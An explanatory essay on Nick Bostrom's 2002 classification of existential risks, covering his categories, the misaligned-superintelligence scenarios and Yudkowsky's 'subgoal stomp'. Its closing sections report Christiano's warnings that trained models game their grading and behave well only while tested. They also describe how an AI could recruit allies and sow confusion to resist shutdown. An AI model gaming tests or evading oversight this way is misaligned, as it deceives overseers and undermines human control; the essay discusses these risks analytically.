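# Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers: Nick Bostrom's 2002 classification of existential risks

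## What did Bostrom's 2002 paper classify, and what are its four categories?

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as a risk of human extinction, or of a lesser disaster from which neither people nor their descendants could ever recover. He sorted these disasters into four groups: bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out suddenly. In a crunch, people survive but never become the far more capable beings that Bostrom thought they might. In a shriek, such beings do arise, but almost everything worth having is missing. In a whimper, the future starts well but slowly goes bad.

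Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace the idea of human extinction by natural causes from the poets and novelists of the early nineteenth century to the scientists who warned about nuclear weapons, pesticides and nuclear winter. But they date existential risk studies, as a unified field, to Bostrom's 2002 paper. Earlier authors had mostly written about particular threats and worried about extinction or the collapse of civilization. Bostrom considered all the threats together and counted as an existential risk anything that would stop humanity from fulfilling its potential.

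### From a talk to a paper

Bostrom first presented the scheme in April 2001, to an audience that took radical technology seriously. He was then in the philosophy department at Yale University, and he spoke at a Foresight Institute weekend gathering in Palo Alto, California. The institute promotes nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. The talk's title, as given in the Future of Humanity Institute's one-line notice, *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015), ends with the words "How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong". According to the Foresight Institute's schedule (2001), Eric Drexler, the institute's chairman, surveyed the prospects of nanotechnology on both mornings, and small groups met in the evenings to discuss the "singularity", a hypothetical time when technical change becomes so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. Bostrom spoke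 to a special-interest group, away from the main programme.

On 12 May 2001 Bostrom put a written version of the talk online. In an email headed with the paper's title, Bostrom (2001) warned of spoilers for anyone planning to hear him give the talk again at the Transvision conference in Berlin. In a note to Foresight's readers (*Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*), he called the text a "beefed-up" version of the talk, said it gave particular attention to destructive uses of nanotechnology, and wondered whether it might become a white paper for the institute.

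Bostrom changed the abstract between the May 2001 version and the published one. In the earlier version he named only nanotechnology and machine intelligence as sources of danger, and wrote that the potential of "human civilization" was at stake. In 2002 he added nuclear holocaust as a well-known threat, and wrote instead of the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life". The newer phrase can include successors who are not biologically human, and much of the classification depends on including them.

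The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the paper in March 2002. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce had founded the journal in 1998 as *The Journal of Transhumanism*. According to the *Journal History* of the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies, as it has since been renamed, its purpose was to offer peer review to work that many mainstream journals avoided as too speculative, radical or interdisciplinary. A contents list from the Journal of Evolution and Technology (2003) includes the economist Robin Hanson on how to live in a simulation, the roboticist Hans Moravec on when computer hardware will match the human brain, and a survey of attitudes to freezing the dead. Although Bostrom co-founded the journal, Oxford University's archive lists his article as peer reviewed, and he thanked several anonymous referees.

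### Transhumanism, Leslie and Joy

Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, especially in intellect and lifespan. Beard and Torres see this movement as the reason the study of existential risk took shape when it did. Transhumanists hoped that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and machine intelligence would bring a splendid future, but the same technologies could destroy everyone first. Transhumanists also believe they have more to lose if progress stops than people who expect the future to be much like the present. They therefore regard an early end to progress as a catastrophe in itself, and Bostrom built that judgement into his categories.

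Others had already discussed most of the threats on Bostrom's list. For the catastrophes that kill everyone, he referred readers to the first two chapters of *The End of the World* (Leslie, 1996), the Canadian philosopher John Leslie's survey of the dangers facing humanity. In *The end is nigh* (Leslie, 1996), a newspaper summary of the book, Leslie listed nuclear and biological war, loss of the ozone layer, runaway greenhouse warming, new diseases, asteroid impacts, accidents in particle accelerators, "grey goo" (tiny self-copying machines that consume everything) and replacement by computers. He thought grey goo was two or three centuries away and full-sized computers were the nearer danger, partly because they helped to control nuclear weapons.

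Leslie also estimated the chance of human extinction within five centuries, first guessing 5 percent and then raising it to 40 percent because of the cosmologist Brandon Carter's "doomsday argument". The argument starts from the fact that about one in ten of all humans ever born are alive today. That is an ordinary place in history if humanity ends soon, but if humanity fills the galaxy, perhaps fewer than one human in ten million will have lived so early. A hypothesis becomes more likely when it makes the evidence less surprising, so the fact that we are living now should raise our estimate of the chance that the end is near. Bostrom thought the argument might be sound in theory but that the real case did not meet some of the conditions for applying it, and he did not use it in his list.

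Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the future doesn't need us" in *Wired* in 2000. The Register's news report on the essay, *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000), describes Joy's main fear as self-replication in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Joy considered these technologies more dangerous than twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction because people could work on them without a massive research facility. The reporter doubted that a robotic world was possible within a lifetime and pointed to "the relative failure of artificial intelligence" as a lesson. Such scepticism was respectable in 2000, and Bostrom was writing against it.

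Bostrom cited the controversy and thanked Joy for discussions. He made the same point about small facilities, arguing that nanotechnology would be hard to regulate because it requires neither rare isotopes nor large, conspicuous factories. Joy had proposed giving up certain lines of research, but Bostrom doubted that anyone could enforce a complete ban on a technology with large commercial potential. He recommended changing the order in which technologies arrive by slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them, an approach he called differential technological development.

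### A grid of six kinds of risk

Before dividing existential risks into four groups, Bostrom separated them from other risks. He described the size of a risk by its scope (the number of people in danger), its intensity (how badly each of them would fare) and its probability (the best current subjective estimate). He combined three grades of scope with two of intensity to make a grid of six cells. In the journal version, he put an example in five cells and an X in the sixth.

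| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X (existential risk) |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Theft of your car | Death |

A group can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it. A terminal harm either kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly, so that they can no longer live anything like the life they hoped for. Nonfatal examples include a life sentence in prison or severe, permanent brain damage for one person, and permanent enslavement for a people. The existential cell holds every harm that is both global and terminal, including some that leave billions alive.

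Bostrom classified some terrible global harms as endurable rather than terminal. They included a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would be terminal for the cities under attack but would not be an existential risk. He called the two world wars, the Black Death and AIDS "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", a phrase that Beard and Torres borrowed for the title of their history. He insisted that endurable harms can still be unacceptable, but the remark is cold, and it reflects a gap in his grid. A harm's place on the grid depends on how many people it reaches and whether they can recover, and hardly at all on how much they suffer.

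Bostrom defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A dark age that eventually ends does not qualify, however long it lasts, and neither does a slight permanent loss. The definition refers to intelligent life rather than *Homo sapiens*, so the disappearance of the biological species would not qualify if worthy successors lived on.

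Bostrom thought that existential risks had to be managed differently from other risks. Societies learned to handle fires, epidemics and car crashes by trial and error, but an existential disaster would leave no chance to learn from the mistake. Safety from such disasters is also a global public good. Everyone benefits from it whoever pays, so markets will tend to supply too little. Hardly anyone had studied the subject, and he remarked that there was more scholarly work on the life of the dung fly.

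### Why an impossible disaster can still be a risk

Bostrom thought that, apart from large comets and asteroids, there had probably been no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century. He considered the first test of an atomic bomb to be the first existential risk created by people. Some of those involved had feared that the explosion might set off a runaway reaction and "ignite" the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this could not have happened, but Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk. In his sense, people run a risk if what they know at the time requires them to assign some probability to a disaster, even if it later turns out to have been impossible.

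The reason is that people can base a decision only on the best estimate available, and the true odds may come to light too late to help. People can therefore reduce a risk of this kind just by finding things out. Beard and Torres note that scientists quickly dismissed the worry about the atmosphere. In Bostrom's terms, the risk shrank as they did so, though nothing about the air or the bomb had changed. The risk that remained on the day of the test depended on how far anyone could trust the calculations.

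Bostrom applied the same rule to nuclear war. He argued that an all-out war between the United States and Russia was an existential risk because nobody could be sure that humanity would survive it. The effect on the climate was uncertain, other states might one day build even larger arsenals, and survivors reduced to stone-age conditions might not last. He also cited President Kennedy's reported estimate that the chance of nuclear war with the Soviet Union was "somewhere between one out of three and even".

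This rule alone would admit almost any hazard, so he used low probability to keep the list short. The hazards he left out as too unlikely to cause a global, terminal disaster included supernovae, gamma-ray bursts, supervolcanoes, the loss of biodiversity, air pollution and a gradual fall in human fertility. Yet he kept particle accelerator disasters, although the best physical theories of the day implied that they were impossible. He argued that physicists run experiments because they do not know what will happen, and that they keep discovering strange phenomena. That is a fair argument, but it makes the list look uneven, since supervolcanoes do erupt, and Beard and Torres include them among the hazards that researchers in the field later studied.

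### Posthumanity and the four names

Three of the four categories depend on the idea of posthumanity. Bostrom used the word for a society of beings that people might one day be able to become, with much longer lives and much greater intellectual and physical capacities than people have today. Posthumans might be the great-grandchildren of people now living, or even some of those people themselves, so the word does not imply that humans have died out and been replaced.

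Bostrom acknowledged two sources for the names. T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men" closes by saying that the world ends "Not with a bang but a whimper". All four words appear in the title of the philosopher John Earman's 1995 book on singularities in general relativity, *Bangs, Crunches, Whimpers, and Shrieks*. Bostrom gave the words new meanings unrelated to Earman's physics, so a crunch in his classification does not refer to a collapsing universe.

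**Bangs** are fairly sudden disasters, accidental or deliberate, that drive intelligent life from Earth extinct. For example, a terrorist might release an engineered virus that spreads unnoticed for a long time before killing nearly everyone infected. Bostrom called bangs the most obvious kind of existential risk. He also noted that the definition assumes being alive is no worse than not existing. If it were worse, as the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer had argued, extinction would not be a disaster.

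In a **crunch**, human life continues in some form, but humanity can never develop into posthumanity. For example, a war could destroy modern industry, and the survivors might be unable to rebuild it because modern civilization has already used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals. If they never regain the present level of technology, the result is a crunch, even if they live on for a very long time. A crunch could also happen without a collapse if a dominant religious or ecological movement used sufficiently good surveillance to keep the peace and stop technological progress forever. Bostrom gave Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* as the familiar picture of such a society.

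In a **shriek**, some form of posthumanity comes about, but it is only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. One example is an intolerant world government with mistaken religious or moral convictions that controls advanced technology and permits only a small part of the good that technology could bring. Because the definition depends on what is desirable, nobody can say for certain which futures are shrieks without first saying what is good. Bostrom admitted this difficulty and relied on cases that would count under most reasonable views.

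In a **whimper**, a posthuman civilization arises but then develops, gradually and irrevocably, in a direction that leaves nothing or almost nothing of what people value. The main example is competition. Art, play and affection may slowly vanish if those who devote something to them always lose to those who devote everything to growth. Bostrom did not count an end that physics may make unavoidable. A civilization that lasted until the stars and usable energy ran out would have realized much of its potential, and he thought this might be the best possible ending.

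### The twenty-three entries

Under the four headings Bostrom listed twenty-three scenarios. The table gives them in his order, with the wording shortened in places.

| Rank | Bangs | Crunches | Shrieks | Whimpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | Resource depletion or ecological destruction | Takeover by a transcending upload | Evolution erodes our potential or core values |
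| 2 | Nuclear holocaust | Misguided world government or other static society stops progress | Flawed superintelligence | Destruction by an extraterrestrial civilization |
| 3 | Shutdown of the simulation we live in | "Dysgenic" pressures | Repressive totalitarian global regime | Something unforeseen |
| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | Technological arrest | Something unforeseen | |
| 5 | Genetically engineered biological agent | Something unforeseen | | |
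| 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology ("gray goo") | | | |
| 7 | Something unforeseen | | | |
| 8 | Physics disasters | | | |
| 9 | Naturally occurring disease | | | |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | | | |
| 11 | Runaway global warming | | | |

Bostrom ordered the scenarios in each column roughly by probability, and he offered his ranking of the bangs tentatively, as a basis for discussion. The rankings apply only within a column, so the first shriek is not necessarily as likely as the first bang.

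Bostrom ranked a badly programmed superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human that has been given the wrong goals, fourth among the bangs. In 2002 he thus thought it a less probable cause of extinction than malicious use of nanotechnology, nuclear war, or the end of a computer simulation in which people live without knowing it. The first shriek is a takeover by an upload, a human mind copied from its brain into a computer, which improves itself until it can impose its will on everyone else. The second is a superintelligence with faulty goals. The third is a totalitarian world regime, which might come about if a small group controlled the first superintelligence. In a footnote, Bostrom rated as extremely small the chance that robots of roughly human intelligence would exterminate humanity in a conventional war.

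Nanotechnology appears twice among the bangs because Bostrom thought deliberate misuse much more dangerous than accident. Engineers could guard against accidents by making tiny machines that do not copy themselves or that need a chemical not found in the wild. These precautions would not stop an attacker, and he expected a destructive machine to be much easier to build than a worldwide defence against it, which would give the attacker an advantage for a time. Engineered disease ranks below both nuclear war and superintelligence, but he still took it seriously, citing a recent accident in which Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones.

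"Technological arrest" is the possibility that the step to posthumanity is too difficult. "Dysgenic" pressures would make the species less intelligent if talented people had fewer children for long enough. Bostrom listed this risk but doubted it, because intelligence test scores had risen sharply during the twentieth century, parents might soon be able to choose their children's genes, and natural selection in humans is far too slow to matter. The simulation entry rests on his own argument that future computers might run so many simulations of past people that most minds like ours would be simulated. He knew that some readers would find it frivolous beside nuclear war, but he thought it would be dishonest to omit it unless someone refuted the argument.

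Each group has a catch-all, "something unforeseen", because Bostrom thought it foolish to be confident that anyone had imagined every danger. It ranks seventh among the bangs, above physics disasters, natural disease, asteroids and runaway warming, so he judged an unknown cause more likely to end the species than any of these. It comes last in the other three lists.

The four categories distinguish outcomes, as Beard and Torres observe, but the items listed under each are mostly causes. One cause can lead to several outcomes, so it can appear in more than one category. A nuclear war that killed everyone would be a bang, but one that left survivors who could never rebuild would be a crunch. World government appears under both crunches and shrieks, and superintelligence under both bangs and shrieks.

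### How likely did Bostrom think all this was?

Bostrom compared the categories without using numbers. He thought crunches were much less probable than bangs, and he advised readers to keep them in mind without letting them dominate their thinking, unless technological and economic development slowed substantially. He gave shrieks "substantial probability". Among the whimpers, he wrote that the evolutionary scenario should be "a weighty concern" for long-term strategy, because decisions in the near future might start a process that nobody could stop later. He was content to leave hostile aliens to future generations, who might be able to do something about them.

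For the total, Bostrom described a direct method and an indirect one. The direct method is to give each possible disaster a probability, add up the probabilities and subtract the sum from one, which leaves the chance of success:

P(success) = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

The sum is correct only if the disasters exclude one another, so each p has to be the chance that that disaster is the one that decides the outcome. For instance, two independent dangers of 20 percent each add up to 40 percent, but the chance that at least one of them strikes is 36 percent. Bostrom ranked the risks but never put numbers into this formula.

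The indirect method looks for general facts about the world that limit what anyone can reasonably expect, such as the fact that astronomers have seen no sign of life elsewhere. Somewhere between a lifeless planet and a civilization that spreads visibly across space, there must be a step that life rarely gets past, which Robin Hanson had named the Great Filter. If that step is behind humanity, perhaps in the origin of complex cells, the lack of visible life elsewhere is no cause for alarm. If it lies ahead, most civilizations destroy themselves. Current biology is compatible with the step being behind us, so Bostrom drew little from the argument. But he thought it would be bad news to find independently evolved life on another planet, and worse news the more advanced that life was.

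Humanity's long survival also does not show that the species is hard to kill. Even if disasters sterilized nearly all planets like Earth, anyone around to ask about extinction would be living on one of the exceptions. People get much of their picture of the future from films and novels, and hardly any film shows humanity suddenly vanishing with no heroes and no successors. Bostrom suspected that this "good-story bias" leads people to underrate dull catastrophes. He conceded that research on how people judge ordinary risks was ambiguous and would be hard to apply to existential ones.

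Bostrom's "subjective opinion" was that it would be "misguided" to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 percent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He did not tie the 25 percent to any period, though he did say that the greatest risks over the next couple of centuries appeared to come from the activities of advanced civilization. The figure covers all four categories, so it includes a stagnant world or a future ruled by one selfish upload as well as extinction.

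Both reasons make Bostrom's figure hard to compare with other estimates of the time. Leslie's 40 percent was for extinction alone, over five hundred years. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilization perhaps an even chance of surviving the next hundred years, a figure that Beard and Torres consider of little scientific value, though it drew attention to the subject. Bostrom's figure has no firmer basis, since readers cannot reconstruct it from his preceding arguments. But his case for studying the subject does not depend on it. He wrote that even a probability of about 1 percent would deserve very serious attention because so much is at stake.

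### Four questions in order

Bostrom's four categories sort futures by what happens to intelligent life from Earth. If a sudden disaster ends it, the future is a bang. If it survives but can never reach posthumanity, the future is a crunch, whether the people in it are miserable or content. If it reaches posthumanity but achieves only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable, the future is a shriek. If a good posthuman world slowly and irreversibly loses what made it good, the future is a whimper. Bostrom called any future that avoids all four an "okay" outcome, and he proposed, as a rule of thumb for anyone who wants to help humankind as a whole, making such an outcome as probable as possible.

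## Why does a badly programmed superintelligence appear under more than one category?

Bostrom put a superintelligence with the wrong goals fourth among the bangs and second among the shrieks, and in a footnote he considered it for the crunches as well. Its makers commit the same mistake each time, but the category depends on what the machine does to people and on whether the machine counts as a survivor, which the 2002 paper leaves unclear.

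### A calculator the size of the solar system

The example in the short bang entry depends on the difference between a supergoal, which an agent wants for its own sake, and a subgoal, which it wants only as a means to something else. A person who drives to a shop for bread has driving as a subgoal, and will turn round on hearing that the shop has closed. The driver can judge when to stop, and how much effort or risk is too much, by considering the larger purpose of the trip, but an agent has no higher goal by which to limit its pursuit of a supergoal.

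In Bostrom's example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. For them the solution is a subgoal. They want it out of curiosity or for some practical use, and they also want to be alive to read it. But the makers have mistakenly made solving the problem the machine's supergoal. More computing power makes a solution more likely, so the machine turns all the matter in the solar system, including the person who asked the question, into "a giant calculating device". It does this because it is following its instruction, not because it hates people or has broken down.

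Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would bring about the end of humankind, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". He did not defend this assumption in his section on bangs. He came closest when discussing uploads, where he wrote that great intellectual superiority "may well" bring great power, because such a mind could quickly invent new technologies or perfect designs for nanotechnology. Anyone who doubts that intelligence brings power so easily can accept everything he wrote about goals and still reject the conclusion.

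### Yudkowsky's version

Bostrom referred readers to "Friendly AI 0.9" for further analysis. It was a draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits people and does not harm them, even after it has improved itself far past the human level. He released the finished version on 15 June 2001, about a month after Bostrom first put his paper online.

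Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, called the mathematical problem scenario the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe. Someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, and the AI exterminates humanity while converting the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing. He described it as a variant of one of the failures people most often asked him about, so the idea was already in circulation. According to *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, it possibly originated with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research.

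Yudkowsky, whom Bostrom cites, thought that competent designers could avoid the catastrophe. He called the error a "subgoal stomp", meaning that a subgoal overrides the supergoal it was supposed to serve, and he saw two ways it could happen.

An AI with good supergoals might not look far enough ahead to notice that its plan would hurt people. Yudkowsky thought designers could easily guard against this. With even a crude check, such as the number of grams of matter a plan would affect, the system could tell that it should examine the consequences more carefully. An AI clever enough to rebuild the solar system would also be clever enough to notice that doing so kills people. A design prone to such blunders would make many small ones in the laboratory first, so the catastrophe would not come as a surprise.

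Alternatively, the makers might make solving the hypothesis the AI's supergoal, perhaps its only one. Bostrom used this version, which Yudkowsky thought would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". The makers would be turning one of their own subgoals into the machine's supergoal without including its context. The machine would not know that a proof needs somebody to receive it, or that nobody wants one badly enough to kill six billion people. Yet Yudkowsky admitted that subtler forms of the mistake were common, especially among people who hoped to control AI with simple, fixed orders. He wanted designers to give a machine both the order and the reasons behind it.

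Yudkowsky also explained why such a modest request might lead a machine to use up a solar system. Some subgoals are "convergent", meaning that they help with almost any supergoal. Examples are improving oneself and, wherever extra computing power helps even slightly, converting matter into computers. The gain from using up the last planet may be minute, but it is reason enough if the machine's goals give no weight to leaving things as they are. A great many badly chosen goals, not just mathematical ones, would lead a powerful machine to the same step. He did not think convergence was fatal to his project, because a supergoal that includes people's welfare would outweigh any gain from destroying them. He concluded that the first AI to become superintelligent had to be Friendly.

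Bostrom ranked this mistake fourth among the causes of extinction, though the author he drew on considered it a gross and avoidable blunder. Bostrom did not argue that the makers would be so careless, and said only that "we might make a mistake". The two agreed about what the mistake would be and what would follow from it, but they seem to have differed over how easily competent people would make it.

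### Does the machine count as a survivor?

In a bang, "Earth-originating intelligent life" goes extinct. A superintelligence built by people on Earth is itself intelligent and originates from Earth, so if it keeps running after everyone has died, the outcome is not literally a bang. It cannot be a crunch, because in a crunch human life continues, or a whimper, because a whimper starts with a flourishing posthuman civilization. That leaves the shriek, which requires "some form of posthumanity".

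For Bostrom, posthumanity meant a society of beings that people might become. The calculator is hard to see that way, because nobody becomes it and a single machine is hardly a society. On this reading, the best-known AI scenario in the paper fits none of the four categories, although it meets the paper's general definition of an existential disaster.

In footnote 11, however, Bostrom treated a superintelligence as something that could count as posthumanity. He attached the note to "something unforeseen", the last item on the crunch list. He thought it "questionable" whether a badly programmed superintelligence that decides to hold humanity back indefinitely could count as a "whimper". It would have to be so limited that it was not itself a form of posthumanity, he wrote, or else the outcome would be a shriek.

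"Whimper" is almost certainly a slip for "crunch". Bostrom used "crunch" for a humanity that survives but can never develop further. The condition about the limited machine also makes no sense for a whimper, which cannot begin until posthumanity has arrived. The journal's copy and the copy on his website both have the wrong word, although the website copy corrects other errors. For instance, it raises the yield of the Hiroshima bomb from 2 kilotons to about 16.

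With the word corrected, the note describes a machine strong enough to stop everyone on Earth from ever advancing, yet too narrow to be a successor to humanity. A system that only monitored every laboratory and blocked certain kinds of research might qualify. It would resemble the static world government that Bostrom listed as a crunch, with software in place of police. Any machine with broader abilities would count as posthumanity, and the same oppression would then be a shriek.

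If a sufficiently powerful superintelligence is a form of posthumanity, the machine that turns the solar system into a calculator should count too, and its victory should be a shriek rather than a bang, even though every human is dead. There are several ways to justify classifying it as a bang, but Bostrom did not spell any of them out.

Bostrom did not make consciousness part of his definition of a bang, even though he warned in his appendix that the activities that prosper in the future might not involve any consciousness. Someone who denied that the calculator is intelligent life, on the grounds that it has no experiences, would be adding a condition to his definition.

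The machine might also not last. Yudkowsky discussed "once-off" goals, which no later event can undo, and a proof seems to be one. An AI that had achieved its only goal would have no reason to prefer one action to another. He thought it might fall idle, pursue some leftover subgoal, or behave at random. If it fell idle for good, intelligent life from Earth would be extinct after all. The category would then depend on what the machine does after it finishes its work.

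The most likely explanation is that Bostrom was thinking about people when he wrote the entry and about intelligent life in general when he wrote the definition. In the entry he refers to annihilating "humankind", and he begins his discussion of crunches by noting that some of the bangs would wipe out *Homo sapiens*. Elsewhere he uses a stricter standard. When he describes a disaster too dull for a film, humanity vanishes "without being replaced by some other civilization", which suggests that he saw replacement as a different kind of event.

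If successors of any kind count, machines that killed everyone and then built something magnificent would not have caused an existential disaster. But if only humans and their descendants count, the machines would have caused one, whatever they went on to achieve. The 2002 paper does not settle which standard is right, though Bostrom returned to the question in 2013 and the philosopher Hilary Greaves has since given her own answer.

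The table shows how the 2002 definitions would classify the results of one mistake, assuming the machine achieves little of value.

| What happens to people | Status of the machine | Category |
|---|---|---|
| All die | Stops working, or does not count as intelligent life | Bang |
| All die | Counts as intelligent life but not as posthumanity | None of the four |
| All die | Counts as posthumanity | Shriek |
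| They live on but can never advance | Too limited to count as posthumanity | Crunch |
| They live on but can never advance | Counts as posthumanity | Shriek |

### What happens to the ranking

The shriek entry, "flawed superintelligence", is a single sentence in which Bostrom raised "again" the possibility that a badly programmed superintelligence takes over and pursues the faulty goals it was given by mistake. He did not say whether anyone survives. The bang entry has the same cause, so only the outcome can explain why he listed the scenario twice.

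Splitting a cause in this way can mislead anyone who uses the lists to decide which dangers matter most. Bostrom gave no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that deliberate misuse of nanotechnology has a 5 percent chance of causing an existential disaster, always by killing everyone. Suppose also that a badly programmed superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of causing one, made up of 3 points for extinction (a bang), 6 for a shriek and 1 for a crunch. Nanotechnology would then rank above superintelligence on the list of bangs, by 5 to 3, although superintelligence would be twice as dangerous overall. Superintelligence could therefore be fourth among the bangs and still rank much higher among dangers in general.

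The categories are more useful for judging how bad each outcome would be, or for noticing that survival is not enough, than for preventing disasters. Prevention requires acting on causes, so people working on it need to know the total risk from superintelligence across all the categories.

### Why not a war with robots?

Bostrom thought the popular version of an AI catastrophe, a war of extermination by robots, was very unlikely. In footnote 12 he wrote that the idea was common in the mass media, and he cited Kevin Warwick's 1997 book *March of the Machines* as a defence of it.

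Bostrom gave no reason, but his condition for the bang entry suggests one. A superintelligence is dangerous because of its enormous intellectual advantage, and robots of human ability would not have that advantage. They would also have to fight people who already controlled factories, power stations and armies. His remarks on good-story bias suggest another reason, since a war with robots makes a good story by giving human heroes a chance to fight back.

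Bostrom attached the footnote to the catch-all at the end of the shrieks, although extermination sounds like a bang. If robots won such a war, intelligence from Earth would survive in them, so shrieks might be the right category. The placement may also be just an accident of layout. Either way, he mentioned extermination by robots under the shrieks and extermination by a superintelligence under the bangs.

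### The case for getting superintelligence early

Bostrom listed superintelligence as a possible cause of extinction, but he also argued that it would be better to have it sooner. His scheme of differential technological development counted it among the protective technologies that people should speed up. A superintelligence could advise on policy, and it would speed up nanotechnology so much that less time would pass between the first dangerous self-copying machines and a working defence against them.

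Bostrom wrote that the dangers of superintelligence are ones "that we will have to face at some point no matter what". He also argued that developing superintelligence first could make nanotechnology safer, but that having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The one exception he allowed was if it were important to reach superintelligence by uploading, or copying human brains, in which case nanotechnology would help greatly and might have to come first.

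The argument for hurrying depends on how much haste raises the risk from superintelligence itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of causing disaster whenever it arrives, and that nanotechnology has a 1 percent chance of causing disaster in each year of waiting. The total risk is then about 26 percent with a twenty-year wait and about 14 percent with a five-year wait. But if haste makes the builders more careless and raises the risk from an early superintelligence to 25 percent, the total for the five-year wait rises to about 29 percent, slightly more than for the twenty-year wait.

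Bostrom did not discuss this possibility, but his account of the danger gives reason to consider it. The bang entry concerns a mistake in choosing the superintelligence's goals, and people generally make fewer mistakes when they have had more time to study a problem. His policy of changing the order in which technologies are developed would then favour speeding up research on goals and slowing development of the machine itself.

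Bostrom claimed that superintelligence was coming "no matter what", but his doubts about bans applied mainly to technologies that need neither rare materials nor large plants. Developers today train the most capable AI systems in large data centres, on specialised chips that few companies can make. These data centres are more like conspicuous plants than a nanotechnologist's small laboratory, so his reason for expecting any ban to fail is weaker for AI than he supposed.

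### Asking for a proof in 2026

Twenty-five years after Yudkowsky described his scenario, people did ask an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported an attempt by its model Claude. Claude did not settle the question, but it produced a partial result, offered to write it up as a paper, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced a full proof found with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had accepted it. Neither attempt led to the destruction of the solar system that Yudkowsky had described.

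Both conditions for the catastrophe were absent. The proof was not Claude's one overriding purpose, and Claude was not so much more intelligent than humanity that it could take whatever it wanted. The episode does refute the crude idea that asking for a proof is dangerous in itself, but neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky held it.

Yudkowsky was alarmed all the same. In a comment that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he called the hypothesis the mathematical result that people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. He expected the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compared the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent, which is not weapons-grade but might be enriched further. He added that a week earlier forecasters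 had still expected a proof in 2035. He was now worried about what else a machine that could solve the problem might be able to do, whereas in 2001 he had been discussing what a machine might do in order to solve it.

A proof is also an unusually safe thing to ask for, because a computer can check it. If it passes, the person who asked has what they wanted. Most requests can't be checked this way, which matters because of how developers now build AI.

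### From written goals to trained ones

Today's developers train their leading AI systems, which are large neural networks, instead of writing goals into them as the phrase "badly programmed" suggests. They give a network tasks, score the results, and adjust the network so that whatever earned a high score becomes more common. The score stands in for what the developers care about, such as useful and honest work, so in the 2002 paper's terms it is a subgoal. If the network ends up pursuing the score for its own sake, a subgoal has become a supergoal without anyone deciding that it should.

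Yudkowsky described this version of the error within a few years of the first. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* he imagined an AI whose fixed aim is a "reward button" that people press when the AI pleases them. This AI might fill the solar system with ever larger representations of its total reward. Another AI, trained to make humans smile, might fill it with tiny smiley faces. The outcome for the solar system is the same as in the Riemann case, but in both examples the fault comes from the method of training.

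In 2001 Yudkowsky had been more confident. Some people asked whether an AI might come to prefer a subgoal such as curiosity to Friendliness itself, because curiosity kept earning it positive feedback. He replied that they were projecting human psychology onto machines, and that feedback should not be able to alter supergoals in the kind of AI he wanted to build. He did say that feedback might wipe out whole systems of thought in neural networks. The industry went on to build neural networks, so his reassurance does not apply to its systems.

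Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures on the new form of the worry in Toronto in November 2026. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests, and earlier led alignment research at OpenAI. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, he fears that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano also said AI systems can tell when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for.

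This weakens the best of Yudkowsky's reasons for calm. He expected a faulty design to reveal itself through many small mistakes in the laboratory, long before it could do serious harm. Researchers have seen such mistakes in systems that game their tests. But a system that recognizes a test may behave well only while the test lasts, which would make it look better in the laboratory than it is. Yudkowsky also thought greater intelligence would help with plans that overlook their side effects. It doesn't help here, because a system that aims at the score gets better at reaching it by any available route as it becomes more capable.

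Christiano also explained more fully than Bostrom had how an AI could use its intelligence to gain power. As Gibbs reports, he said that an AI working against a company or a government could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting aims against one another. If officials then tried to shut it down, the public might not be able to tell whether the AI, the government or the technology companies had caused the trouble. This account rests mainly on a political assumption, that people are as divided and easy to confuse as Christiano thinks, and it requires no new physics or tiny machines.

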